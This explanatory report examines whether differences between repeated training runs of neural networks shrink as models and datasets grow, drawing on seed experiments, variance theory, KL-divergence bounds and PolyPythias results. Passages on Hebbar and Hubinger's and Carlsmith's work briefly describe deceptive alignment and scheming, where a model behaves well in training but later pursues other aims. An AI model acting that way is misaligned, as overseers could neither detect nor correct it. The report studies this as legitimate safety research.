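# Whether path dependence in training shrinks as models and datasets grow

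## What is path dependence, and how is it measured?

In machine learning, path dependence is the degree to which a trained model's behaviour depends on accidents of its training, such as the random numbers it started from, the order in which it saw its data, or a small change in procedure. Two developers can train the same kind of model on the same text and still end up with different models. How much the models differ is an open question, and may depend on their size. Most repeated-training experiments use models far smaller than the ones companies now sell, because training a large model even once is so expensive. If the differences between runs shrink as models and datasets grow, results from small models overstate the problem for large ones. Otherwise, the largest models depend on chance just as much, and hardly anyone can afford the repeated training runs needed to check.

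### Training runs and random seeds

A neural network consists of connected layers containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training repeats the same step many times: the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure and produces one model.

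A training run starts from random weights, called the initialization. Developers also shuffle the data before training the network on it in small batches, so the data order is random too. Both come from a random number generator, and the number used to start the generator is called the random seed. To find out how much chance matters, researchers repeat a run with a new seed, keep everything else the same, and compare the finished models.

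Language models are trained in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as the first stage, in which a model takes in billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller and narrower dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. A fine-tuned model therefore depends on two seeds, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. Pretraining variance is the part of the variance in the model's answers that comes from the pretraining seed, and fine-tuning variance is the part that comes from the fine-tuning seed. Fine-tuning is cheaper than pretraining but still expensive to repeat. *Planted in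 Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, used three fine-tuning seeds and noted that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models.

Studies differ in what the seed controls, which makes their results harder to compare. A narrow spread between seeds may just mean that the experimenters varied less. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new language models, nine seeds at each of five sizes, and each seed set both the initial weights and the data order. The seed also changed the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffled documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed set both the initial weights and the data order for one group of image experiments, but only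 the initial weights for the experiments on chess games and on a simpler regression task.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) varied initialization and data order separately, training ResNet-32, a small image classifier, five times in each setting. With neither fixed, two runs gave different answers on 7.96% of test images. Using the same initialization cut this to 5.74%, while using the same data order left it almost unchanged at 7.87%. Fixing both brought it to zero on a CPU. On a GPU, which nearly everyone uses for training, 3.7% remained because its arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable, and the weights drifted apart within 100 steps.

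That result came from a small vision model in 2021. In language models, data order may matter more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs of a 160-million-parameter model that varied only one ingredient at a time, and found somewhat greater variation from data order. But this finding relies on one outlier seed, and the paper measured which training examples contributed least to learning, which is only weak evidence about the models' answers.

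Rounding errors in a chip can alter what a model predicts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated the mechanism in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both on the same batches in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks diverge reliably, but the same tiny change later was not. They tested for divergence partly by measuring the error along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rises along the line, the networks are in separate low-error regions. They may still behave identically, because reordering a network's units changes its weights but not the function it computes, so comparing behaviour requires comparing outputs.

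### Hebbar and Hubinger's definition

The term entered AI safety discussions largely through *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022). The post uses it to mean how strongly a trained model's behaviour depends on the details of its training run, and groups eight properties under the term.

The first two are the ones that repeated training can test directly. Variance across runs is how much the final models differ when only the seed changes. Sensitivity to small changes in the setup is how much they differ when, say, two laboratories use broadly the same architecture and approach but every detail of the implementation is different. (A new seed is a milder disturbance than a new laboratory, so seed experiments may understate path dependence.)

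The next two concern the shape of the differences. Models might vary along a smooth spectrum, or they might fall into distinct clusters. As an example of clusters, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine models that answer five related reasoning questions with all yes or all no, never a mixture. If there are clusters, they might be stable, so that a model returns to its cluster after a small push towards another but stays in the new one after a larger push.

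The remaining four are about time. The first of these is whether an observer can predict the finished model from its state halfway through training. The second is whether early interventions affect the final result. The third is whether circuits, the parts of a network that each do an identifiable job, survive to the end or are replaced by better ones during training. The fourth is whether training has what the post calls a closed-form inductive bias. Inductive bias is the tendency of training to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. It has a closed form if someone could tell which of two solutions is more likely by inspecting them, for instance by counting their components, without tracing the order in which the network learned things.

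Hebbar and Hubinger group these eight properties together because they "hypothesize without proof" that they are correlated, and they guess that a general factor of path dependence lies behind them all. Almost all of the evidence on scale is about variance across runs. Falling variance also means that early interventions wash out and that halfway inspections lose their value only if the eight properties do move together. The post leaves open whether more consistency between runs really means less consistency over time. Hubinger's talk from the same year, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), describes a case with both, in which similar runs all arrive at the same place and the early stages of any one run already show where that is. The starting point can also survive in part. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats its survival as a matter of which parts of final performance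 come from the initial condition and which parts training erases.

The two authors remained "mostly agnostic" about whether path dependence is high or low. Hubinger, in his talk, leaned "a little bit" towards low but considered both live possibilities. One commenter under the post would have bet on basically no path dependence for most current architectures, because the field's results replicate so well. Another thought that nobody had conclusively shown low path dependence for any training process, because that would require showing that two models are equivalent on basically all inputs, and suggested asking about particular training processes instead of machine learning as a whole. The second commenter's argument is stronger, because replicating a score is much weaker than showing that models behave the same way, and path dependence could easily differ between pretraining and fine-tuning.

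High and low path dependence each have benefits and risks for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If path dependence is high, two developers using nearly the same recipe may get models with different goals, and a recipe that worked once may not work again. But early interventions can last, and the result of a safety check halfway through training has a good chance of still holding at the end. If path dependence is low, data and architecture largely determine the outcome. Developers then need to worry less about luck, but they are less able to change the outcome by intervening early, and if the standard recipe produces a bad goal, it will tend to do so for everyone. Hubinger's main concern was deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only to pursue some other aim later. Such a model behaves the same as a sincere one throughout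 training, so developers can't tell from that behaviour which one they have.

### Four measures, from coarse to fine

The coarsest way to compare runs is by average accuracy or loss over a whole test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower loss is better, and a model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token. Van der Wal and colleagues define stability using the standard deviation of such a metric across runs. More generally, seed variance is how much any stated measure varies between runs that differ only in the seed.

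Averages can match while the answers underneath do not. Suppose two models each answer 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the results break down like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 810 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 110 |

Suppose two models each score 85% on a 1,000-question test, so comparing their averages shows no difference. If each model correctly answers 40 questions that the other gets wrong, they differ in correctness on 8% of the test. Instance-level disagreement, the share of questions that the two models answer differently, is therefore at least 8%. It could be as high as 19%, because the models may give different wrong answers to the 110 questions they both miss.

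Bhojanapalli and colleagues call this disagreement churn, and they prove that it can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is 30% here. It can be as low as zero, since two imperfect models can make exactly the same mistakes. Accuracy alone therefore shows only that the two models disagree on somewhere between 0 and 300 questions. The image classifiers in their study were similar to the example above. The runs that disagreed on nearly 8% of images had an average accuracy of 91.66%, give or take 0.12 points.

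Raw agreement looks better than it should on tests with few options, because two models that guess at random on a yes-or-no test agree half the time. van der Wal and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the 1,000 questions each had four options and both models spread their answers evenly over them, chance agreement would be 25%, and an observed agreement of 92% would give a κ of about 0.89.

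Two models can also choose the same answer with very different confidence. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) picks this up, because it compares the full probability distributions p and q that two models assign to the next token s:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · ln( p(s) / q(s) )

The sum runs over all possible tokens and is zero only when the distributions are identical. Suppose one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both would pick tea, so they don't disagree, but the divergence from the first to the second is 0.23 nats. The divergence is 0.31 nats in the other direction, so it makes sense to average the two.

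Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, average this KL divergence over pairs of seeds and over many contexts. They explain that correlations between models' predictions, which earlier work had often used, can mislead. Two untrained models are almost identical because both give nearly equal probability to every token, yet their small random deviations have a correlation near zero. Two models that base their predictions only on how common each word is, and differ only in how sharply they favour the common ones, have a correlation near one even though their predictions differ. KL divergence requires models that divide text into the same tokens, but runs of a single recipe meet this requirement.

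It also exposes runs that went wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the nine new 410-million-parameter models from the PolyPythias collection and found that the two whose loss had spiked during training stood well apart from the other seven. The study left both out of its average. That is reasonable for learning how healthy runs differ, but a developer who can afford only one run may get a bad one, so it is worth checking whether a reported spread includes the failures.

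All these comparisons depend on which inputs the researchers choose, and test questions usually resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution behaviour is what a model does on inputs unlike those it trained on. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, which it can do perfectly by colour or by shape. The two rules give different answers only when someone swaps the colours. He reports that networks then always go by colour, so the training runs agree even on these unusual inputs. As a counterexample, he cites a set of fine-tunings of BERT, an early Google language model, all on the same data, which performed alike on some later tests and completely differently on others. Accuracy, disagreement and KL divergence all work on unusual inputs too, but it is hard to think of the right inputs to test, and the ones that matter most for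 safety may be situations that no tester has built.

### More parameters, more data, or both

"Scale" is as ambiguous as "agree". It can mean more parameters with the data held fixed. The Pythia models, which the PolyPythias collection extends, vary in this way. They range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them trained on the same corpus of about 300 billion tokens. The repeated runs in PolyPythias only include models with up to 410 million parameters.

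Scaling up can mean training on more data while keeping the model size fixed. For a fine-tuned model this is ambiguous, since either the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning set could grow, and the two may have different effects. Extra passes over the same text lengthen training without adding new data.

It can also mean both together, as in compute-optimal training, where developers increase model size and training length in step to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. This third meaning is closest to how the industry grew. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier progress came largely from larger models with more data and computing power in initial training.

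The distinction affects what a trend can prove. Every Pythia model is trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest gets about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the 410-million-parameter model about 730. Larger models therefore have less data per parameter, and if agreement among them is higher or lower, either difference could be the reason. Since the start of 2025, capability gains have also increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, neither of which is scale in any of the three senses.

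## Why might larger models and more data make separate runs agree?

There are three main arguments for expecting separate runs to agree more as models and datasets grow. The first is that a wider network averages over more units, which reduces the effect of its random starting weights. The second is that all runs on the same text have the same target, so runs that get close to the target must also be close to each other. The third is that a network with billions of weights may have a route from any starting point to whichever solution training favours. All three have some merit, but they give little assurance that runs will agree in situations too rare to affect the average loss.

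### Averaging over many units

Suppose a researcher trains many copies of a network on the same data, each from different random weights. For some input, let y be the right answer, f the prediction of a single run, and f̄ the average prediction over all the runs. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f − f̄)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is the error that all the runs share. The second is the variance from initialization, which measures how far runs scatter around their average. There is no cross term because the runs' deviations from their average cancel out. Only the variance matters for path dependence, because the squared difference between two runs is, on average, twice the variance, however large the bias is.

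In theory, the variance falls roughly as 1/width, where width is the number of units in each layer. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the runs average 9 with a standard deviation of 2, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4. If the bias stays put while the network widens, the numbers change like this:

| Width | Parameters | Variance | Average squared error | Typical gap between two runs |
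|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 4× | 16× | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 16× | 256× | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.7 |

The gap between runs shrinks slowly as models grow. Halving it takes four times the width, which means sixteen times as many parameters, because the parameter count grows as the square of the width when the number of layers is fixed.

The 1/width rule comes from averaging, as in opinion polling. A network's output adds up small contributions from many units, and the average of w independent random quantities has a variance proportional to 1/w. Training complicates this because the units adjust to one another and stop being independent. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, handled this with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the prediction on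 another. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel is the same for every seed and stays fixed during training, so it can't cause differences between runs. In a network with N parameters, the kernel varies between seeds in proportion to N^(−1/4), and the predictions vary with it. Squaring that gives a variance proportional to 1/√N, or 1/width.

They tested the idea on networks that sorted images of handwritten digits into odd and even. Once a network was large enough to fit all 10,000 training images, its test error fell slowly as it grew further. But when they averaged the predictions of 20 runs, the error barely changed with network size. On that task, almost all the benefit of a bigger network came from less variation between runs. A fixed kernel poorly describes most useful networks, which learn their own internal features as they train. But *Disentangling feature and lazy training in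 deep neural networks* (2019) measured the same fall in fluctuations with width in networks that learn features.

The analysis by Geiger and colleagues also implies that, as width grows, individual answers become consistent across runs more slowly than accuracy does. Changing the seed slightly shifts the boundary that a two-way classifier draws between its classes. The number of inputs that get a different answer is proportional to the shift. Some of these changes fix mistakes and others create them, so over many runs they cancel to a first approximation, and the test error rises only with the square of the shift. Quadrupling the width should therefore remove three quarters of the error that comes from noise, but only half of the cases where a run departs from the average answer. Runs can easily still disagree on individual inputs when their test scores no longer visibly differ.

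*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) includes this argument in a wider theory that also covers data. With a fixed dataset, the gap between the loss and its limit is proportional to 1/width as the network widens. With a fixed network, the gap is proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of examples, because two random samples of the same size differ less as that size grows. Measurements in the paper matched both predictions across several architectures and datasets. However, the width experiments used only about 100 training examples and networks far wider than that, while the data experiments used networks of roughly 1,000 parameters and many more examples than parameters.

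Language models are not in either position. Bahri and colleagues think real training is closer to what they call the resolution-limited regime, where more parameters or data improve a model mainly by letting it make finer distinctions between inputs, rather than by reducing noise. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that theories that fix model size and scale only the data offer limited insight into language models, whose size and data grow together. Researchers have observed exponents of around 1/20 to 1/10 for language models, which means a tenfold increase in scale reduces the loss by only 11 to 21%, whereas an exponent of 1 would reduce it by 90%. Seed noise may still be falling as 1/width, but the steady improvement of language models with scale is not evidence that it is.

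### When more data makes the noise matter more

Adding data without adding width can make initialization account for a larger share of the remaining error. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* by training small networks on a simple task, learning a polynomial. For every setting, they trained 400 networks, using 20 random training sets and 20 initializations, and measured what share of the error disappeared when they averaged over the initializations. That share rose steadily as the training set grew.

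The reason is that the two kinds of error shrink in response to different things. On this task an infinitely wide network's error falls as 1/P², where P is the number of training examples. The variance from initialization is about 1/N, where N now stands for width, and extra examples do little to remove it. The two are equal when P² is about N, so noise takes over at around P = √N. The experiments agreed, with the sample size at which noise made up half the error growing roughly as √N. For a network 1,000 units wide, √N is only about 32. (The formula leaves out a constant, so that is a guide to how early the crossover can come and not a prediction of where it is.)

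This result may be less worrying for language models. If the error from limited data falls as 1/P^β, noise takes over at a dataset size of about N^(1/β), where N is the width. Atanasov and colleagues note that β is often below 2 on realistic tasks. When the data grows tenfold, the width has to grow by a factor of 10^β to keep noise from dominating. That factor is 100 for β = 2 but only about 1.26 for β = 0.1, which is similar to the exponents seen in language models. Nobody has shown that the formula applies to language models, but if it does, ordinary growth in model size is more than enough. In networks that learned features more strongly, noise also became dominant only at larger dataset sizes.

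The result also measures seed noise as a share of the total, which can grow even if the noise itself does not. A dataset ten times larger might leave the difference between two seeds unchanged, or even reduce it, while reducing everything else faster. Seed noise would then matter more to someone who wants the most accurate model, even though the two runs would behave at least as much alike as before.

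### How wide is wide enough?

The theory describes infinitely wide networks, so how well it applies to real ones depends on how close they come to that limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and small language models at many widths and compared them throughout training. They chose the scale of the starting weights and the learning rates so that networks of every width keep learning features. If all networks beyond some width behave like an infinitely wide one, runs with different seeds at that width must also behave like each other.

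On an easy task with five million small images, a network only 128 units wide tracked the behaviour of an infinitely wide one for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, networks needed a width of about 512 to come close over four passes. A language model trained for one pass over Wikitext-103, a modest corpus, needed about 4,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was wider than all of these, at 12,288 units. As width grew, not only average loss but also predictions on single test items moved closer to those of the widest network.

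On the harder tasks, though, narrow and wide networks agreed early in training and then diverged, the narrower ones first. Late in training, the loss still approached a limit as width grew, but at a rate that varied by task and differed significantly from 1/width. The variance across seeds did shrink in proportion to 1/width, but at narrow widths it was much smaller than the bias. A large ensemble of narrow networks, trained separately and with their predictions averaged, could not match one wide network.

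That is the opposite of what Geiger and colleagues saw on handwritten digits, where averaging gave nearly all the benefit of extra size. The contrast suggests that noise reduction is the main benefit of size on easy problems and a minor one on hard problems. This is mildly good news about path dependence, because narrow networks on hard tasks apparently make much the same mistakes, so their errors come more from being narrow than from luck.

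Reusing data weakened the pattern. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes over 200,000 images, the variance on the training images did not vanish at any width they tried, although it came close to zero on test images. In a smaller dataset, giving half the images wrong labels made the variance much larger. Repeating data was therefore a poor substitute for new data in these experiments, which could matter to developers who run short of new text.

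The biggest gap in this evidence is that all these comparisons hold training time fixed while width grows. The paper explicitly makes no claim about increasing both together, which is what developers do. Longer training moves networks away from the infinite-width limit and greater width moves them closer to it, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger in frontier models.

### A shared target

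Separate runs may agree because they are trained toward the same target. This argument needs no assumptions about width or how training works. Text has some distribution p, which gives the true probability of each next token in each context. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that language models that fitted this distribution perfectly would all make the same predictions. Real models fit it imperfectly, so the argument also depends on how far apart two good but imperfect models can be.

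A model's loss has a floor, because even the true probabilities can't tell anyone which word comes next with certainty. The excess loss is the distance above this floor, and it equals the average KL divergence from p to the model. Turning it into a limit on disagreement requires a distance that can be added up along a path. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

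where the sum runs over all possible tokens s. It goes from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no token in common. If it is 0.2, no token or group of tokens can differ in probability by more than 0.2 between the two.

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p ‖ q) / 2 )

To prove this, we split the tokens into two groups, those more probable under p than under q and the rest. Treating each group as a single outcome leaves the total variation unchanged and can't increase the KL divergence. The first group has probability a under p and b under q, so the total variation is a − b. If we hold a fixed and move b away from it, the KL divergence starts at zero and changes at a rate of (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Because b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, the size of that rate is at least 4|b − a|, and integrating it gives a divergence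 of at least 2(a − b)².

The earlier example of tea and coffee shows that the inequality gives a fairly tight bound. The divergence there was 0.23 nats, so the total variation could be at most 0.34, and its true value is 0.3.

Now take two models, q₁ and q₂, each with an average excess loss of at most ε nats. In any one context, the distance between them can't exceed the distance from q₁ to p plus the distance from p to q₂. Apply Pinsker's inequality to each leg and average over contexts. (An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so it is safe to average first.) Each leg is at most √(ε/2), and together they give

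average TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ 2√(ε/2) = √(2ε)

If each model's loss is within 0.02 nats of the lowest possible, the average total variation distance between their predictions is at most √0.04, or 0.2. At 0.005 nats it is at most 0.1. Cutting the excess loss to a quarter halves the bound. The derivation doesn't assume that the models differ only in their random seeds, so the bound also applies to models from different laboratories or with different architectures, provided they divide text into the same tokens.

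This is the cleanest of the three arguments, but it has two practical problems. The first is that nobody knows the floor, so a developer can measure a model's loss to many decimal places without knowing how much of it is excess. Repeated runs end with losses very close together, but the small difference between them is not ε. Two models could have exactly the same loss while both sit 0.3 nats above the floor, and the bound would then allow an average distance of 0.77. The second problem is that the bound is no use when ε is half a nat or more, because it then allows a distance of 1, which is the maximum possible.

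The bound only limits how much runs can differ, so they can move apart while each one improves. It guarantees agreement only once they reach the target. Fehlauer and colleagues observed runs moving apart in the small PolyPythias models. Between about step 256 and step 2,000 of training, the loss kept falling while models trained from different seeds rapidly grew less alike. Before that stage, the models had mostly learned how common each word is, which they all learn in the same way. Then they began to use context, and at first each model used it differently.

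Second, the bound covers only one token at a time, and differences compound over a longer answer. Suppose the distance between two models is 0.1 at every token. Even with their random choices matched as closely as possible at each step, their outputs will differ somewhere in a 20-token sentence about 88% of the time. Many of these differences will be harmless changes of wording, but in a long chain of reasoning, an early difference can lead to a different conclusion.

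### Many routes to one solution

Neither argument so far explains how training reaches a particular solution. A run might get stuck near the first workable one it meets, and its starting point would then matter a great deal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training, raises another possibility in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, might "find a way" to whichever kind of model it favours, because a space with enough dimensions will contain a route to it. Enough training would then lead to that kind of model whatever path the run took. For instance, a model might first acquire one goal, and further training might gradually replace that goal with a different one that is simpler or needs less computation.

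Hebbar and Hubinger had made a similar suggestion in a footnote to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, giving the argument for low path dependence as "paths are always abundant in high-dimensional spaces". A network with a billion weights has a billion independent directions to move in, and it can avoid getting stuck if just one of them lowers the loss.

Neither source treats this as established. Carlsmith offers it as a possibility, but for the rest of his discussion he assumes that the order in which training builds things can have a lasting effect. One reason he gives for doubt is that SGD can't jump to a better solution. It has to get there through tiny changes that each improve the score, so a route is of no use unless the gradient points along it. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists related obstacles. A feature that a network learns early may already handle the cases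 that a better feature would, leaving no error to drive the better one's growth. Some mechanisms also have several parts that are useless until all of them are in place.

Researchers can test part of the argument by looking for paths between networks that they have trained separately. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues were the first to construct low-loss paths of this kind at scale. Those paths were curved. Straight ones, like those that Kwok and colleagues checked between their copied networks, are a stricter test, and the usual measure is the loss barrier. Take two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, mix the weights in proportions λ and 1 − λ, and find the largest value of

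L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)]

where L is the loss. If both networks have a loss of 0.3 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.2. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected.

Independently trained networks of ordinary width usually fail this test, but part of the failure is superficial. Unit 7 in one network may have the same function as unit 52 in the other, so averaging the networks' weights combines units with unrelated functions. Reordering units doesn't change what a network computes, so it is fair to match them up first. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, for wide enough networks, some reordering removes the barrier with high probability. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines a strong version of this, in which one reordering of a given network connects it to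 every other network in the set. If this version holds, any two of the others are joined, without being reordered, by two straight segments that meet at the reordered network.

Experiments supported the link to width. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, at various widths and matched up their units. The barriers remained at normal width but fell to zero as the networks widened. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that this required 4 times the normal width for VGG-16 and 32 times for ResNet-20.

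Later work suggests that wide networks probably don't all find the same solution with its parts labeled differently. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) measured how strongly the matched units correlated and found that the correlation barely changed with width, even though the barrier fell. The paper attributes the lower barrier to wider networks' greater tolerance of noise, including the noise of having another network's weights mixed into their own.

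Ito and colleagues went further and skipped the matching altogether. They averaged the weights of very wide networks as they stood, and the merged network was nearly as accurate as the originals. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width, the loss of accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 when they matched the units first. Shuffling the units at random before merging did no serious harm either. (To bring the loss barrier near zero as well, they had to rescale how confident the merged network was.)

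They traced this to the merged network acting as an ensemble of the two original networks. At every layer, its activity was close to a scaled-down sum of the two networks' activity, so its final answer was close to the average of their two answers. The effect relied on the weights being low-rank, which means that each layer acts along relatively few directions and leaves room for a second network beside the first. Weakening the part of training that keeps weights small tends to raise the rank, and when they did this, the effect disappeared.

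This makes linear connectivity weaker evidence that runs agree. An ensemble works well even when its members disagree, and often benefits from the disagreement because their separate mistakes partly cancel. Two wide networks could therefore be linearly connected and still give different answers to many questions.

The experiments also test less than the argument from many routes requires. They show paths along which the loss doesn't rise, but SGD needs paths along which it falls. If good solutions form one large, flat, connected region, nothing pushes a run across it, and runs with different seeds will stop wherever they reach it. Only a slope towards one solution would bring them together. A preference for small weights or the remaining excess loss could create such a slope, but experiments would have to show that separately. The barrier experiments also used image classifiers, mostly with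 small datasets such as CIFAR-10, so they are at best suggestive about language models.

### Situations too rare to count

Suppose one token in ten million appears in a certain kind of context, and one model's loss on those tokens is 5 nats higher than another's. The worse model then gives the right token about 1/150 of the probability that the better model does, so if the better model gives that token a 90% probability, the worse one gives it 0.6%. Yet this raises the average loss by only 5 divided by 10,000,000, or 0.0000005 nats, which is too small to detect by comparing training losses.

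The bound from the shared target doesn't help in rare contexts. If a kind of context makes up a fraction r of all text, a model with an average excess loss of ε could have an excess loss of up to ε/r on it, and the limit on the distance between two models becomes √(2ε/r). When r is one in ten million, this rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.00000005 nats. Two models with an average excess loss of 0.005 nats must be close on average, but that loss is a hundred thousand times too large for the bound to constrain them in these contexts.

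Averaging over units has a similar limitation. Variance shrinks as 1/width, but its starting size can differ for every input. The experiments measured variance on ordinary test items, so two wide networks that agree closely on those could still disagree widely on a strange one. Having many routes to the better solution also doesn't help much when the slope towards it comes from a few tokens in a billion.

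Runs may still agree on rare contexts. In a corpus of 300 billion tokens, one in ten million is still 30,000 tokens, and each of them moves the model slightly in the right direction. That may be enough for every seed to learn the same thing. But in small models, Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and ended training further apart on infrequent ones than they were before training.

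## How closely do repeated pretraining runs match in loss and test scores?

Repeated pretraining runs usually end with nearly the same loss and nearly the same average test scores. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by only half a point in average score, and runs with different seeds also stayed close together in models as small as 14 million parameters. But there is no good evidence that the spread falls as models grow. It seems to be low at every size tested, apart from occasional runs that go wrong. Runs with matching scores still disagree on many individual answers.

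### Ten seeds at five sizes

The PolyPythias collection is the best source on this question because it varies both model size and random seed. Counting the original Pythia models, it has ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run took 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters so they could use their limited computing budget for more seeds and checkpoints instead of bigger models.

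The models were scored on eight standard tests. Four were too hard for any model to beat chance, so they can't show whether seeds differ in skill. The other four were ARC-Easy and SciQ, which consist of science questions; PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense; and LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. On these four, larger models scored higher, and seeds of the same size scored similarly, with two exceptions at 410 million parameters.

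Runs with different seeds also learned on much the same timetable. Scores started to improve at around step 1,000, or two billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammar and meaning from the models' internal activity, and the probes' scores mostly levelled off by about step 10,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, test scores fell somewhat at every size except 410 million parameters, an effect that earlier work had also found in small language models. The probe results followed similar paths at every size, with correlations between sizes averaging 0.94 to 0.99. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found that across 18 runs, including single runs of up to 12 billion parameters, literary text did more to move the models towards their final weights early in training, while scientific and technical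 text did more later.

Two runs can learn at the same pace and still end up with different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's κ to correct for chance agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. The early peak is probably misleading, because the researchers suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answer. On a four-option test where each model chooses the options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

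They also compared each model with its own earlier checkpoints. At step 10,000, a model's agreement with its final checkpoint was about 0.5, roughly the same as its agreement with a different seed. After that, agreement with the final checkpoint rose while agreement between seeds did not, so each run was settling on its own set of answers.

### The two runs that went wrong

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, and none of the other 48 runs did. Seed 4 did much worse than seed 3. In a regression that explained 99% of the variation in final scores at this size, seed 4 was at −2.8 standard deviations and seed 3 at −0.6, while the other eight runs were between 0.3 and 0.5. Seed 4 alone therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variance among these ten runs.

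To see when the two outlier runs began to go wrong, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at every checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each point in a sequence to one of a small number of recurring states. Healthy runs passed through five states in order. The two outliers left this sequence long before their test scores dropped, and later fell back into earlier states. But this gave little warning, because reliably predicting a run's final score took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

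The runs with loss spikes used the same recipe as the others and differed only in seed, so their failures count as path dependence. The results also fit Hebbar and Hubinger's distinct clusters better than a smooth spectrum, since eight runs are close together and two are apart from them.

It is less clear that the problem grows with scale. Both bad runs were at the largest size, which would happen only about 4% of the time if two bad runs fell at random among the 50. But two failures are very few, and a pair at any other size would have looked striking too. The chance that both would fall at the same size, whichever size that was, is about 18%.

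Developers' choice of learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, gives indirect evidence about loss spikes. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) used one learning rate for models from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, but cut it by 40% at 7 billion to keep training stable. If larger models need lower learning rates, then spikes probably do become more likely with size when the recipe stays the same. Developers change the recipe, though, so the largest models need not spike more often in practice. Developers can also see a spike in the loss curve and abandon the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but they get no such signal when two healthy runs give different answers.

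### Larger models, fewer seeds

Repeated runs are scarce above 410 million parameters. The largest set that van der Wal and colleagues describe is from Madaan and colleagues (2024), who trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across those runs, and they note that the checkpoints were not public, so outsiders could not measure the variation themselves.

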